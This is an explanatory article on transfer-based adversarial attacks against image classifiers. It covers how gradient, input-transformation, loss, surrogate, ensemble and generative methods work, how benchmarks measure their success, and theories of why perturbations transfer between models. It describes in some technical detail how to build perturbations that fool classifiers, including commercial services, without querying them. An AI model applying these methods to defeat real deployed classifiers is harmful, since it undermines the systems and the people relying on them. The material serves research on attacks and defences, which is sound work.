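# Transfer attacks on image classifiers: how gradient, input-diversity, frequency-domain and generative methods work and compare

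## What is a transfer attack, and how is its success measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A transfer attack tries to make a classifier, called the victim model, mislabel a photograph without access to the classifier's inner workings. The attacker uses a second classifier, called the surrogate model, whose inner workings they can inspect. They alter a photograph slightly until the surrogate mislabels it, then submit the altered photograph, called an adversarial example, to the victim, expecting it to err too. Transferability is the extent to which examples made on the surrogate also fool the victim. Most comparative work on transferability uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

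### The attacker's problem

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in these operations, called weights, are learned from labelled images. A photograph x is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. The network f uses this list to compute a probability for every label, and outputs the most probable one.

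Training requires a measure of error, the loss L(f(x), y), where y is the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. During training, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how much the loss would change if each weight rose a little) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. This gradient shows whether slightly raising each of the image's 150,528 values would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

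Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

x′ = argmax L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the image with the highest loss among all images close enough to the original. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so attackers take one or more steps along the gradient and accept a loss that is high enough. In a transfer attack, the f in this formula is the surrogate. The formula does not include the victim, so success against the victim has to be measured separately.

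Whether an altered image is close enough to the original depends on the choice of norm. Transfer research mostly uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, limits that change and is customarily 16/255. Many programs rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so this budget allows a change of up to 16 in the original units. A red value of 100 may end between 84 and 116, and a value of 250 between 234 and 255, since 255 is the highest value the file format allows. If a gradient step raises the 100 to 119, the attack sets it back to 116. This step is called projection, and it amounts to clipping because the maximum norm treats every value separately. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so all 150,528 values in the image can change by 16 at once.

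Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ in how noticeable they are. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks under the same maximum-norm bound and found that they scored very differently on five image-quality metrics and in a user study.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier gives that label. To do this, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and lowers the loss instead of raising it. Making a classifier label a photograph of a dog as anything other than a dog is much easier than making it choose "window screen", so measured success rates are higher for untargeted attacks.

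### What the attacker sees of the victim

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute its gradients directly. All other attacks are black-box attacks, which differ in what the victim model returns to the attacker.

A score-based attacker submits images to the victim and reads the probabilities it returns, or the raw scores behind them. The attacker can then estimate the gradient numerically from small differences between the scores. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, names ZOO as one of the first accepted methods of this kind. Estimating a single gradient by changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries at the image size above, so a practical method has to use fewer.

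A decision-based attacker receives only the victim's final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that this can be enough for a successful attack. The paper's untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the victim already labels differently from the photograph. It tries a random sideways move and then a small move towards the photograph, keeps the result only if the label is still wrong, and repeats. On the ImageNet network VGG-19, the remaining perturbation had a median squared size of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, between the results of two white-box attacks, DeepFool (1.9 × 10⁻⁷) and Carlini & Wagner (5.7 × 10⁻⁷). But each trial move requires a query to the victim.

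A transfer attacker makes the adversarial example without feedback from the victim model, and so cannot correct an image that failed. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this setting "one-shot". The attack is harder to notice because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, there are no suspicious queries for the victim's operator to flag.

Papers classify transfer attacks differently. *BlackboxBench* (2023) and *Back in Black* treat them as a separate class from score-based and decision-based attacks. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) puts them under decision-based attacks, and *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) puts them under score-based attacks. The decision-based label fits an early method by Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker trained the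 surrogate on labels returned by the victim. It fits poorly when the attacker downloads a pretrained network and never queries the victim, as in the benchmarks.

Brendel and colleagues add that a transfer attacker must know something about the victim's training data to train a surrogate. Most experiments meet this requirement implicitly, because the surrogate and victim are both trained on ImageNet. However, an earlier test on a commercial service showed that a transfer attack can succeed without such knowledge.

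### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed the wrong label and used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to look for the smallest change that produced it, whereas the formula above fixes the size of the change and maximises the loss.

They also discovered transfer. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. They then perturbed images just enough to fool a network from the first half every time. A network of the same architecture from the second half mislabelled 5.9% of these images, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the pixel range on average, the second network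 mislabelled 43%, against 2.7% with random noise of that strength. The likely reason is that the smallest change that fools one network takes the image just past that network's decision boundary (the border between the images it labels correctly and the rest), which may not be far enough to cross another network's boundary. Searching for the smallest possible change is therefore a poor way to make examples that transfer, and later transfer attacks generally set a fixed limit on the size of the change instead.

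Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the computation cheap. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Every value in the image moves by the full budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why such small changes have large effects. The model multiplies each of n values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. For n = 150,528 and ε = 16/255, that is about 9,400 times m. If the signs were random and the weights equal in size, the sum would typically shift by only about 24 times m, because most of the changes would cancel.

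Researchers disagree about how well this argument applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption that a network is close to linear around each image. FGSM still works, however. In the demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each pixel value by about 1/255 of its range altered the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

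The same paper also used the method as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a quarter of its range, an ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network. Examples made against the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one in 19.6% of cases, while transfer in the other direction succeeded in 40.9%.

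All of these transfer measurements used small networks and small images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured transfer on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five classifiers (three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the others. Untargeted examples made with an iterative optimiser fooled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the surrogate they were made on, but did so on another network in only 0% to 4% of cases. Gaussian noise was far less effective as an untargeted attack and never produced a chosen label.

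Liu and colleagues then optimised each image against four of the networks at once and tested it on the fifth. This raised the targeted success rate on the fifth network to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network was left out. They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and label list they did not know. It gave 18% of the targeted examples made on four networks a label close in meaning to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. The researchers judged closeness in meaning by eye, so these two figures are more subjective than the others.

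The perturbations in these experiments were large by present standards. Liu and colleagues measured size by the root mean square of the changes, which was about 23 for untargeted examples made on one surrogate and about 30 for targeted examples made on four networks. Under a maximum-norm budget of 16, the root mean square cannot exceed 16. Their results established that transfer happens at ImageNet scale, but their success rates are not comparable with those from later benchmarks.

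### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate. For a set A of adversarial examples xᵢ′ with true labels yᵢ, Wang and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ]

Here |A| is the number of examples, f is now the victim, and the bracket is 1 if the victim's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a targeted attack, it is 1 only if the victim returns the chosen label.

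Suppose an attacker alters ten photographs with the target label "fire engine", and the surrogate gives all ten that label. The victim still labels four correctly, labels two "fire engine", and gives the remaining four some other wrong label. The untargeted success rate is 6/10 = 60%, because any wrong label counts. The targeted success rate is 2/10 = 20%, because only "fire engine" counts. The 100% success rate on the surrogate is a white-box result and does not measure transfer.

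The formula also counts errors that the victim made before the attack. If the victim had already mislabelled one of the six photographs, leaving that photograph out would give a success rate of 5/9, or 56%. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only photographs that every network labelled correctly. They reported their untargeted results as accuracy on the altered images, so a low number means a strong attack. Subtracting their figures from 100% gives the 61% to 95% above.

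### The standard experiment

Wang and colleagues ran more than one hundred attacks under common settings. Their comparison, called the Wang benchmark here, provides many of the figures researchers can now use to rank methods. It uses 1,000 images from the ImageNet-compatible dataset, each with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks, and resizes them from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. Each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the success rate, and the sampling error of a success rate near 50% is about 1.6 points.

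The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless an attack requires a different one. The budget is 16/255 in the maximum norm. Untargeted attacks take 10 steps of 1.6/255, which add up to exactly the budget, so under plain sign steps a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Targeted attacks take 300 steps of the same size, which could move a value by 480/255, so projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

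Steps of 1.6 also produce fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to save adversarial examples as image files before testing them, because several studies have evaluated unrounded values that a real attacker could not submit.

Eight of the victims have no defence. Four are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image and build up from local patterns: ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The other four belong to the vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another through a mechanism called attention: the original ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The benchmark adds five defences:

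- AT is a classifier that has undergone adversarial training.
- HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, is a network that cleans the image so that the classifier's internal features come out as they would for the unaltered original.
- RS, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes a majority vote.
- NRP, the neural representation purifier, is a cleaning network whose training examples carry perturbations designed to distort a classifier's internal features.
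- DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it, together with much of the perturbation, by means of a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

Zhao and colleagues group HGD, NRP and DiffPure together as purification networks. Their comparison, the Zhao evaluation, tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. It also has an entry called AT, which may not be the same network as the AT in the Wang benchmark.

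Some attacks in the Wang benchmark use surrogates other than ResNet-50. Most attacks that combine several surrogates use all four CNNs, attacks designed for transformers use ViT, and some methods train their own surrogate. Attacks that modify the input image, the loss or the surrogate normally run on top of MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, so their scores include the effect of momentum.

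Each row ends in an average over all 13 columns, including the surrogate, ResNet-50, to which the attacker has full access. FGSM's 13 success rates add up to 393.4, which gives the printed average of 30.3%. FGSM scores 49.2% on ResNet-50 and averages 28.7% on the other 12 models, to which the examples had to transfer. Excluding the surrogate makes a larger difference for I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. I-FGSM scores 99.6% on the surrogate, and its average falls from 27.7% to 21.7% without it.

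## How are the families of attack told apart, and what must the attacker have for each?

Most transfer attacks build on I-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step with a small step size α:

g = ∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ), y)

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(g))

Here x′ₜ is the image after t steps, f is the surrogate, and "clip" projects the image back into the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues, who call their baseline PGD, point out that an attacker can change four parts of this step: the image fed to the surrogate, the surrogate itself, the loss, or the gradient. They define one family of attacks for each part and a fifth for generators, which replace the whole loop.

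### What each family changes

Gradient attacks use the same image, surrogate and loss as I-FGSM, but change what the attacker does with the gradient. In the best-known version, momentum, the attacker adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones and steps in the direction of the total's sign. Suppose three upward steps of 1.6 have raised a red value from 100 to 104.8, and its gradient at the fourth step is −2. I-FGSM lowers the value to 103.2. With momentum, a running total of +5 becomes +3, so the value rises to 106.4.

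An attacker who varies the input replaces f(x′ₜ) with f(T(x′ₜ)), where T is a random change such as resizing the image, shifting it or adding noise. The attacker uses the changed copy only to compute the gradient, and the perturbation still builds up on the original image.

Other attackers change the loss. Before a network computes probabilities, it computes intermediate results, called features, layer by layer. Zhao and colleagues write the feature version of the gradient as

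g = ∇ₓ d(f_l(x′ₜ), f_l(x))

where f_l(x) stands for the features of image x at layer l and d is a measure of distance. The attacker pushes the altered image's features away from those of the original and expects the label to change as a consequence.

The attacker can also replace f with a modified surrogate, f′, which may be the same network with a different rule for passing gradients backwards through its layers, or a network the attacker has retrained. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates in the same step and, as Wang and colleagues explain, averages their probabilities, raw scores or losses.

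A generator G is a separate network that takes a photograph and outputs an altered one: x′ = clip(G(x), ε). Once the attacker has trained it against the surrogate, each new photograph needs one pass through G and no gradient. Since clipping comes last, the same generator works at any perturbation budget.

### Four published classifications

Wang and colleagues have six families because they separate ensembles from other changes to the surrogate. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents TAA-Bench, a code library of ten attacks, and sorts the wider literature into five families, which differ from Zhao's five. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses four. The table aligns the families by the part of the attack that changes.

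| Part that changes | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the gradient | Gradient stabilization | Gradient-based | Gradient editing | Input augmentation and optimizer |
| Input image | Input augmentation | Input transformation-based | Semantic similarity | Input augmentation and optimizer |
| Loss | Feature disruption | Advanced objective function | Target modification | Gradient computation |
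| Surrogate | Surrogate refinement | Model-related | No family of its own | Gradient computation or substitute model training |
| Number of surrogates | No family of its own | Ensemble-based | Ensemble approach | No family of its own |
| Whole loop | Generative modeling | Generation-based | Generative architecture | Generative modeling |

These papers use the word "gradient" for different families of attack. Wang and colleagues use "gradient-based" for momentum and related methods. Li and colleagues use "gradient computation" for changes to the loss and the backward pass, and they group momentum with input changes in another family.

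The line between using one surrogate and using several is also unclear. The LGV attack retrains a single network at a high learning rate and collects versions of it along the way. Wang and colleagues count it as an ensemble attack, but Li and colleagues count it as substitute model training. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) avoid the question in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, by placing all ensembles under surrogate refinement.

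Short names are unreliable too. PI means "pre-gradient guided" in Zhao's tables and "patch-wise" in Wang's, and these are different attacks. The generator that Zhao and colleagues call CDA is CDTP in the Wang benchmark, and what they call GAPF is LTP. Wang and colleagues also list two unrelated attacks under the name ATA.

### Where the classifications disagree

Variance tuning is the clearest disputed case. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to the current image several times, computes a gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean. The "variance" V is that mean minus the gradient of the image without noise. The attacker then adds V to this noise-free gradient. Wang and colleagues treat this as a correction to the gradient, so they classify the attack, VMI-FGSM, as gradient-based. Zhao and colleagues classify it as input augmentation because the attacker feeds in noisy copies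 and averages their gradients.

Both descriptions are accurate. In the form that Wang and colleagues print, the update uses

∇L(x′) + V(x′) = ∇L(x′) + (mean gradient of the noisy copies − ∇L(x′))

The two ∇L(x′) terms cancel and leave the mean gradient of the noisy copies, which matches Zhao's description. Li and colleagues list variance tuning under gradient computation and test its noise separately as an input augmentation.

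The choice of family matters because Zhao and Wang both recommend comparing attacks within families. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% over the 13 columns of the Wang benchmark, which ranks it 12th of 27 gradient attacks. The same score would rank it 14th of 20 among the input transformations.

The line between gradient attacks and input transformations is also unclear elsewhere in Wang's tables. FoolMix, which blends blocks of random pixels into the image before computing the gradient, counts as a gradient attack, while Admix, which blends in a photograph from another category, counts as an input transformation.

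MIG and TAIG, two attacks built on integrated gradients, are also classified inconsistently. An ordinary gradient describes the surrogate at one image. To get an integrated gradient, the attacker averages the gradients along a path of images from a reference picture to the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's average by how far that pixel changed along the path. Researchers designed this to measure how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. Both attacks use it in place of the ordinary gradient, and MIG adds momentum. Wang and colleagues list MIG as a gradient attack and TAIG as a new objective function, though nothing in the mathematics requires separate families. Jin and colleagues place MIG with the attacks on features, on the grounds that integrated gradients are more similar across models than ordinary gradients are.

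Much of this follows from an explicit rule of Zhao and colleagues, who assign each attack to exactly one family, according to the technique its inventors claimed as the main contribution. Their families therefore cannot overlap, but an attack's family depends partly on how its inventors described it. Wang and colleagues say that the methods are not mutually exclusive, and Jin and colleagues discuss GE-AdvGAN, a generator trained with edited gradients, under two headings.

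### Why frequency is not a family

Some attacks work on an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the image as a sum of cosine patterns from coarse to fine. The transform is reversible, much as two neighbouring pixel values of 100 and 104 can be recorded as an average of 102 and a difference of 4 without losing information. "Frequency" therefore describes how the image is represented, while the other families are named for the part of the attack they change. An attacker can use the DCT in almost any part of the attack.

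Wang and colleagues accordingly scatter the frequency attacks over four families:

- SSM and MFI are input transformations. SSM adds noise to the image and rescales it in the frequency domain before computing the gradient, and MFI mixes in fine detail from other images.
- FGSRA is a gradient attack. It combines the current gradient with gradients from images that are close to the current one in frequency.
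- GE-AdvGAN and FAP are generation-based. GE-AdvGAN uses frequency-changed images to train its generator, and FAP concentrates the perturbation on the frequencies that matter most to the classifier.
- CMF is model-related and mixes low-frequency features while it computes gradients on the surrogate.

Zhao and colleagues mention frequency changes in passing, as a kind of input augmentation, and none of their 23 attacks is built on the DCT. Jin's scheme puts SSM (under the name SSA) and a second DCT attack, CPA, under semantic similarity, and lists a frequency-based search called FSPS both there and under gradient editing. So none of these papers has a single row or table that shows whether frequency attacks transfer better than pixel attacks.

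### Can a classifier recognise the families?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their families correspond to visible differences in the images. They altered 500 photographs with each of 24 attacks, the 23 in their comparison plus the PGD baseline, to produce 12,000 adversarial images. They then trained a ResNet-18 on 400 images per attack to identify which attack had been used, and tested it on the remaining 100. The network identified the correct attack 60.43% of the time and the correct family 75.61% of the time. Random guessing would identify the correct attack about 4% of the time.

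The family score is higher partly because naming the right attack also means naming the right family. If both figures come from the same predictions, 38% of the wrong guesses were in the right family, compared with about 16% if wrong guesses were spread at random over the other attacks. So attacks within a family resemble each other more than chance would explain.

The network recognised the generators perfectly, but its accuracy on the other 19 attacks was about 50%. It did poorly on the input augmentation attacks and on PI, whose perturbations look much like those of the other momentum attacks. The input augmentation family is also where Zhao and Wang disagree over variance tuning.

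In their main evaluation, Zhao and colleagues ran the gradient attacks for 10 steps and all other iterative attacks for 50. A classifier could therefore appear to recognise the gradient family when it had only learned to spot perturbations made in 10 steps. To separate the effect of step count from that of family, every iterative attack would have to run for the same number of steps.

Human judgements agreed with the network's results: ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images and generally found images from the same family more alike than images from different ones. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained a classifier only on the labels that the altered images received, it identified the right attack 18.5% of the time at best. The families differ mostly in their perturbations and much less in the mistakes those perturbations cause. The experiment supports Zhao's grouping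 as reasonable, but it did not test other groupings, and Wang's six families might have done equally well.

### What the attacker must have

Suya and colleagues say that earlier surveys sort attacks by method and overlook how much each attacker must know or own. They propose sorting attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim, how detailed the victim's answers are, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with. They consider access to pretrained models separately. Their categories don't match the families above, since two attacks that change the same part of the step can need very different resources.

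The following table lists what an untargeted attack usually requires. A targeted attack requires the attacker's chosen label instead of the true one.

| Family | Surrogate weights | Number of surrogates | True label | Training images | Auxiliary networks | Training before the attack | Victim queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | One | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Input | Yes | One | Yes | Usually no | Sometimes | Sometimes | None |
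| Loss | Yes | One | Depends on the loss | Usually no | No | No | None |
| Surrogate | Yes | One | Yes | For retraining | Sometimes | For retraining | None |
| Ensemble | Yes, for each | Several, or one made into several | Yes | For retraining | No | For retraining | None |
| Generator | During training only | Usually one | Depends on the loss | Yes | The generator | Yes | None |

Gradient attacks ask for least. Anyone who can download a network and label a photograph can run one.

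The entries for input attacks vary because some ways of changing the image require more than others. Randomly shifting or resizing it needs nothing extra. Admix needs photographs from other categories, and STM needs a network that repaints the image in another style. AITL requires the attacker to train a network that predicts which combination of changes will work best on a given photograph.

An attack that uses only a feature distance doesn't need the true label, because it only compares the altered image with the original. Several attacks in this family add the cross-entropy loss, which requires the label. AA, one of the feature attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested, also needs pictures of other categories, because it pulls the image's features towards those of a chosen picture.

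Changes to the surrogate range from trivial to computationally demanding. SGM only gives more weight to the gradient that flows through skip connections, which in some networks carry a layer's input past that layer. It needs a surrogate with these connections but no retraining. RFA needs an adversarially trained surrogate. DSM trains a new surrogate from scratch on the probabilities that an existing network assigns, so the attacker needs a training set, a second network and the computing time.

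Ensemble attacks require several surrogate models, and Jin and colleagues warn that suitable ones are hard to obtain in practice. The difficulty depends on the victim's task. Li and colleagues took ten ImageNet classifiers from a single public repository, so the difficulty is small for ordinary photographs, but it is likely to be serious when nobody has published a classifier for the victim's categories.

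Generative methods shift computation to before the attack, when the attacker trains a generator. Training requires images and a trained surrogate network, and some methods need more, such as the two additional pretrained vision networks that DSVA uses. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks using a newly designed surrogate or generator beat attacks using off-the-shelf surrogates in almost all cases, but noted that the stronger attacks also use more data and computation. A ranking across families therefore partly reflects differences in these resources.

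Every entry in the last column is "none" because an attack that queries the victim falls outside the transfer setting. Suya and colleagues call attacks that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid". In some, the attacker starts from the transferred image and improves it using the victim's outputs. In others, the attacker uses those outputs to retrain the surrogate.

### What the studies assume about the victim

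The table leaves out the largest requirement, which is access to the victim's training data or to a surrogate trained on it. Li and colleagues say that, with few exceptions, researchers test transfer attacks under this assumption. In their own benchmark, the attacker knows nothing about the victim except its training data. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption in their main experiments and leave out transfer between datasets, which they say has rarely been explored.

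A surrogate and victim trained on the same data also share a label set. Both choose among the same 1,000 categories, with the same dividing line between, say, two breeds of dog. In a targeted attack, the surrogate must have the chosen label so that the attacker can aim for it. Two networks trained on the same photographs may also have learned the same accidental regularities, and a perturbation that exploits those would transfer in the benchmark but perhaps not to a company's private model. Google Cloud Vision, whose training data are unknown, is the only victim in the Zhao evaluation that avoids this problem.

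Li and colleagues questioned a smaller assumption. Many earlier studies passed adversarial images directly to the victim, although deployed classifiers usually resize and crop images first, with settings the attacker doesn't know. Li and colleagues made I-FGSM examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them both ways. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without the usual processing and 87.79% with it, so processing removed roughly one in eight of the errors.

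Information about the victim can also leak into an attack through its settings, such as the number of steps, the number of input copies or the layer whose features it disrupts. Zhao and colleagues chose their settings from graphs of how often the examples fooled other networks, then reported results on largely the same networks. Li and colleagues searched through combinations of input changes and momentum variants and kept the one that left the victims with the lowest average accuracy, 42.42%. The next-best combination left them with 42.45%. A real transfer attacker could not draw such graphs or run such a search against the victim.

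How much this inflates the scores depends on the setting. Among the feature attacks, Zhao and colleagues found that the same middle layer always worked best, so an attacker who held back a few networks as stand-in victims would probably have picked it too. The danger is greater with GAP, an early generator. In their experiment, its success rate varied by about 25 percentage points depending on the perturbation limit used in training, even though the limit at the time of the attack stayed at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues used a training limit of 10, which was already customary and so is a fair choice for an attacker who can't test against the victim, but an attacker with a new method has no customary value to use.

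A few generators rely on weaker assumptions about data. The attacker can train CDA on paintings or cartoons and use it on ImageNet photographs, so the training images need not resemble the victim's. The attacker still needs a pretrained classifier to train CDA against. BIA is meant for victims trained on different data from the surrogate. During training, it randomly rescales the surrogate's internal values to imitate networks trained on other datasets. Wang and colleagues also describe ICE, a non-generative method that trains one general-purpose surrogate across several datasets for the same reason.

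The benchmark scores give little evidence of whether these precautions work, because the precautions are designed for unfamiliar data and the scores come mostly from tests on familiar data. The Zhao evaluation tests CDA and BIA on victim models that all recognise ImageNet categories, except for Google Cloud Vision. The Wang benchmark tests CDA only on victim models that recognise ImageNet categories.

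## Why does an image altered against one model fool another?

A transfer attacker computes every step on the surrogate, so the altered image can fool the victim only if both networks respond to some of the same changes. Researchers have traced this shared response to the networks' gradients, to patterns both learned from their training data, and to regions of altered images that both mislabel. A newer theory covers attacks on several surrogates at once.

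### Aligned gradients

Two linear models with four pixel inputs illustrate the mechanism, much like the linear model Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM. Each model scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, and a high score favours the true label. The surrogate's weights are (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and the victim's are (2, 1, 1, −0.5). To lower the surrogate's score, the attacker raises the second pixel, which has a negative weight, by ε and lowers the other three by ε. The surrogate's score falls by 6.5ε.

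The changes to the second and fourth pixels raise the victim's score, so it falls by only (2 − 1 + 1 − 0.5)ε = 1.5ε. An attacker who knew the victim's weights could lower the score by (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 4.5ε, three times as much. If the victim's score is 0.9 above the point where its label changes, a direct attack needs ε = 0.2 and the transfer attack needs ε = 0.6.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general version by treating the victim's loss as linear over the size of the perturbation. If ε limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), the victim's loss rises by about

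ε · ‖∇L_v‖ · cos θ

Here ∇L_v is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the image, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. A direct attack on the victim would raise its loss by ε · ‖∇L_v‖, so cos θ, the gradient alignment, is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves.

In the example, cos θ is 0.72, but only a third of a sign step's effect transfers. The cosine depends mostly on the first pixel, where both models have their largest weight and agree. A sign step changes all four pixels by the same amount, including the two on which the models disagree, so the cosine is only an approximate guide to transfer under the maximum norm used in the benchmarks.

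Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. This is how much the loss at a given image would vary if the attacker retrained the surrogate on other samples of the same kind of data. When this variability is high, the attacker may find a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

They tested these factors on distinguishing handwritten 8s from 9s and on detecting Android malware. In the digit experiment, the surrogate and victim were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each. Surrogates with better-aligned gradients produced perturbations closer to those of a direct attack and achieved a larger share of its damage. For each learning algorithm, attacks from a simpler, more strongly regularised surrogate transferred better than those from a complex one. Attacks from simple surrogates still transferred well when the surrogates were trained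 on only a fifth of the data.

Gradient alignment cannot fully explain transfer, because Demontis and colleagues also fooled random forests, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests and have no usable gradient. One tree tested whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The experiments used two-class tasks and small models, so they don't show how much alignment explains transfer between ImageNet networks.

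### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute transfer to the training data. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. In a two-class task with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature φ is useful if y · φ(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image, and non-robust if the attacker can make it negative. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust ones.

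To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then changed the label in the dataset to match, so the images would look mislabeled to a person. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new network trained on this dataset classified 63.3% of untouched test images correctly. When all images of a category received the same wrong label, so that their visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, the new network still scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%.

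To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a dataset of the second kind, made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made against ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this dataset. Five architectures are a small sample, but a later experiment tested the same link in a different way.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built targeted examples that fool one network while ten others still give the true label. These examples succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time and on a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples succeeded on the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the non-transferring examples with their wrong labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples. So some adversarial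 examples exploit quirks of a single network. But removing the transfer also removed the patterns that help classify ordinary images, which Ilyas and colleagues reasonably took as support for their explanation that such patterns cause transfer.

It is less certain how much of the original result comes from hidden patterns. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Such traces cannot easily explain success in the version with consistent wrong labels, because the visible content points to the wrong label. In Nakkiran's results for that version, the hidden patterns had an effect, but a weaker one than the visible content. Under the maximum norm, the network trained on PGD examples followed the visible content to the wrong label in 40.4% of cases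 and gave the correct label in 23.7%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that non-robust features belong to the data alone. It compares networks trained to predict labels with networks trained for other objectives, such as matching altered versions of the same photograph or filling in hidden parts. Non-robust features were useful only to networks trained in the same way, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between the groups. The training objective therefore helps determine which features two networks share.

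Initial training seems to matter too. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer was strongly associated with shared pretraining. For one attack, transfer depended more on a shared underlying architecture, and for another it depended more on shared pretraining and training data, so one attack could transfer well between two detectors even if the other did not. The study did not measure gradients or internal features, so its results fit more than one explanation.

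### Why a slightly robust surrogate helps

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept the attack fixed and varied the surrogate, using ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean lengths. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 and counted how often each victim model gave the chosen label. The table shows success rates in per cent for an attack that raises the raw score of that label.

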